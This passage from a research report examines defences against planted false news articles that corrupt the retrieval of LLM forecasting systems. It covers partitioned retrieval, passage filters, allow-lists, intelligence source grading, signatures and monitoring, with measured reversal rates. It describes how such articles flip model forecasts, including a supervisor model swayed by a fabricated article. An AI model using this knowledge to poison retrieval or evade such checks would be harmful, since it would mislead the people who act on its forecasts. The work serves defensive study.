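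Content can be false even when its label is accurate. Zhang and Stadie point out that an allow-list would admit paid press-release services, and the fake announcement about Walmart and Litecoin came through one of these, GlobeNewswire. The average Brier score may also understate how much the list harms some forecasts. Losing 8,600 smaller publishers hardly affects a forecast about an American election, but one of them may be the only outlet with a reporter in a town near a front line.

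### Keeping one article away from most of the forecasts

Another approach accepts that some false articles will get through and limits how much each can affect a forecast. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes a method for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents it has retrieved. The model answers from each passage separately, and a fixed rule combines the answers. Because a bad passage can affect only the answer drawn from it, developers can calculate the most damage a given number of bad passages could do.

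Zhang and Stadie adapted this as partitioned retrieval:

1. The operator divides the news archive into eight parts, so that each passage is in exactly one.
2. The model makes eight forecasts, and for each one it can search only one part.
3. The system reports the median, which for eight forecasts is the average of the fourth and fifth in order of size.

Suppose the eight forecasts without an attack are 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32. Suppose also that a false article in a forecast's part of the archive raises that forecast to 0.90. The table replaces the lowest forecasts first, which is the worst case for the median.

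| Forecasts that read a false article | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

The median depends only on the middle values, so one bad forecast moves it by 0.02, however extreme that forecast is, and three move it by 0.06. With four, one of the two middle values is a bad forecast, and with five, both are. The mean moves steadily with each bad forecast, which is one reason averaging gave the AIA and Grok systems little protection. Their agents also share one search index, so the same article can reach all of them.

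In the experiment, partitioning cut reversals from 82% to 14%. The 82% was measured with an article that all eight forecasts read, so the comparison shows the defence at its best. On ForecastBench questions, where an unprotected simple system had to find the article itself, the rate fell from 22% to 14%.

Lu and Zhang made one forecast from each article that passed the relevance check, plus one from no articles, and took the median. A single false article then flipped 18% of eligible forecasts, down from 56%. Without an attack, the Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222, because these small models raise their forecasts when they see many articles at once, and the method shows them at most one at a time. A stronger model might lose accuracy instead, since it could no longer combine facts from different articles.

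Both versions of the defence work only when false articles are a minority. When Lu and Zhang planted five false articles per question, those articles supplied most of the roughly seven forecasts, and the reversal rate was 52%. Planting four versions of the same invented story raised the reversal rate under partitioning from 15% to 38%.

Taking the median also filters out true news that only one outlet has reported. If a single outlet has the first news of a coup, seven of the eight forecasts won't include it. Zhang and Stadie found that partitioning reduced the response to a genuine new article by about a third. When there was no attack, partitioning changed 21% of decisions, compared with 9% for simply repeating the eight forecasts.

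*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) samples documents by search rank or a reliability score, so that trusted sources count for more. It was designed for web search, so it is a natural candidate for forecasting, but Zhang and Stadie list weighting by provenance among the ideas that still need testing in forecasting.

### Both defences together

Zhang and Stadie ran the filter inside each of the eight parts because filtering is weak against altered articles and partitioning is weak against large numbers of articles. The table gives the share of opposing forecasts that reversed.

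| False articles in the archive | Partitioning alone | Partitioning with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented | 38% | 11% |
| 1 genuine, with one fact altered | 12% | 6% |
| 4 altered | 17% | 7% |
| 16 altered | 26% | 18% |

About 9% of forecasts reversed even when the researchers repeated the eight forecasts with no false article, so the combination gave nearly full protection against up to four false articles. Protection seemed weaker against sixteen, when 18% reversed, but that figure comes from only 42 questions and the difference from 9% could be chance.

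With no attack, the combined defence changed 29% of decisions, while simply repeating the forecast changed 9%. The defence discarded 39% of the genuine passages, and the share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Each forecast took 48 language-model calls, 40 for the filter and eight for forecasting, compared with one call in the simplest system.

The operator also has to control the search index, because nobody can divide the open web into eight separate parts. An intelligence agency with its own archive of foreign news could use the combination. The AIA and Grok systems search the web, so they could use only the filter of these two defences. Neither system's published design describes any defence at this stage.

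### How intelligence analysts grade a report

Filters and allow-lists either accept or reject each article. Intelligence services have long used a finer scale, often called the Admiralty Code, which the British Ministry of Defence sets out in *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* (*JDP 2-00*, 2023). An analyst gives each report a letter for the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). An F or a 6 means the analyst has too little information to judge.

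The two ratings don't have to match. An improbable claim from a usually reliable source is B5, and a confirmed claim from an unreliable one is E1. The U.S. Army's *Open-Source Intelligence* (2017) tells analysts to assess the two independently to avoid bias. An allow-list assesses only the source, and a passage filter assesses only the content.

The letter comes from the source's record. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces a version of the rules in which a source with no previous reporting must get an F, though an F doesn't mean that the source can't be trusted. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) gives the same grade to a known source that has never supplied relevant information. A fabricated report on an unknown website would typically start as F6. According to British doctrine, F6 information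 still has value, but the analyst has to judge it without a source record or independent confirmation. Analysts revise grades as more reports come in.

*JDP 2-00* also warns about circular reporting, in which several assessments repeat material from one source and so seem to corroborate each other. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and a report of it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. A second, independent report raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second report copies the first, the probability should stay at 50%. On the same assumptions, someone who counted the twenty Pravda pages about Zelensky's supposed phone call as independent reports would arrive at odds of about 270 billion to one.

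In *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) tells analysts to cite the most original source that has the information in usable form, which helps to expose copies. It also encourages them to summarize which sources meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another. Federal News Network reported that ODNI issued a further standard in December 2024 on citing open-source and commercial information, including services that use AI.

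Analysts also keep the probability of an event separate from their confidence in the evidence behind it. Two analysts may say 50%, one after weighing good evidence on each side and the other because there is hardly any evidence. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) assigns fixed ranges to words such as "likely" (55–80%) and forbids putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. People also find it difficult to keep the two separate. According to the National Intelligence University, the standard didn't define the confidence levels, and agencies have used them inconsistently.

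### What a forecasting system could borrow

The AIA Forecaster already does a little of this. Its supervisor noted thin sourcing in 29% of attacked runs but rarely acted on it. In all 11 runs where the supervisor overrode the agents' average in the direction the fabricated article supported, its own searches had returned that article. A check for circular reporting would catch this, because finding the same article again doesn't confirm its claims.

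Zhang and Stadie suggest, but haven't tested, a rule that discounts any event with a single source. The rule would need no extra calls to the model. Their other figures give a rough limit on its benefit. The AIA system reversed 54% of opposing stock forecasts when the researchers placed the article in its context, and its supervisor had doubts in 29% of runs. If those doubts were spread evenly over the runs and the rule undid every reversal where they occurred, the rate would fall to about 38%. The rule would also discount true exclusives, so an operator would need to know how often the supervisor raises the same doubts about real news.

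A forecaster can keep a doubtful report and weight it by the probability that it is true. In the invented example of missiles at a border, the probability that the border closes is 0.70 if the report is true and 0.20 if it is false. Suppose that uncorroborated reports from unknown websites have turned out to be true 30% of the time. The forecast should then be 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.35. Filtering out the report would leave the forecast at 0.20, and treating it as certainly true would raise the forecast to 0.70. A forecasting system could estimate such rates by recording how often other sources later confirmed each outlet's reports.

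The system would have to give the model this information in a form that affects its forecast. Lu and Zhang found that the claimed publisher made no difference to the forecast, and they conclude that rules about sources have to operate outside the model.

Stated confidence would be easier to add. A system that makes eight forecasts could report their spread next to the median. In the example above, three forecasts of 0.90 leave the median at an unremarkable 0.31, but the spread would show a sharp disagreement that someone should investigate. Lu and Zhang propose something similar, in which disagreement widens the stated uncertainty. The idea is untested, and it wouldn't help if every forecast had relied on the same false story.

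ODNI requires agencies to keep a record of sources that may change, such as web pages, for at least a year. If a forecaster's operator did the same, they could trace every forecast that had used a site later exposed as fake.

### Signed news, corroboration and outside forecasts

Signed news feeds would deal with dishonest labels. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the exact text of an article, and anyone can check it with the publisher's public key. An impostor without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, and changing a single word of the article invalidates the original signature. Signatures would stop false articles under a real publisher's name and altered copies of real articles, which passage filters mostly miss. Lu and Zhang call for this kind of provenance but tested only ordinary labels.

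A signature, like a content credential, doesn't make a text true. A state broadcaster can sign its own propaganda, and a press-release service can sign a fraudulent announcement it failed to check. A system that accepted only signed articles would also lose every publisher that hadn't adopted the technology, which could leave the same gaps in local coverage as an allow-list.

Corroboration would require several independent sources before a claim could move a forecast far. The system would first group near-copies of a story and count each group once. Zhang and Stadie expect this to defeat repeated versions of one article, but they didn't test it, and nobody has measured how much genuine news it would discard. Independence is also hard to establish by comparing wording, since two differently worded articles can rely on the same press release. Zhang and Stadie also raise two untested ideas for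 systems that search the open web. One is to isolate sources instead of passages, so that all the articles from one source reach only one forecast. The other is a filter that runs its own searches, which could look for the trade commission's announcement of the supposed fine against Disney and find none.

Comparing a model's forecast with that of a market or a group of human forecasters could reveal an attack after the forecast is made. In one of Lu and Zhang's cases, the market gave a 1% chance that China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by 30 June, while false articles raised the model's forecast from 15% to 85%. An alarm for large differences between the two forecasts would have caught the attack. Lu and Zhang recommend such monitoring but haven't measured how well it works. Even without an attack, their standard forecaster gave an average probability of 49% on questions where 15% of the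 events happened, so it would have set off many false alarms.

A gap between the system's forecast and the market price can also mean that the system has found real news before the traders have, and a small gap is not reassuring if both have read the same hoax. Where an active market exists, an operator could often just use its price. The comparison is least available for obscure questions, where a false article has the fewest other articles to compete with. A panel of human forecasters could cover some of those questions, but it would be slower and more expensive.

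Zhang and Stadie also propose monitoring the evidence behind a forecast by identifying which passage determined it. An operator could do this by repeating the forecast with each source removed in turn. If removing one article lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.15, a person should check that article before anyone acts on the forecast.
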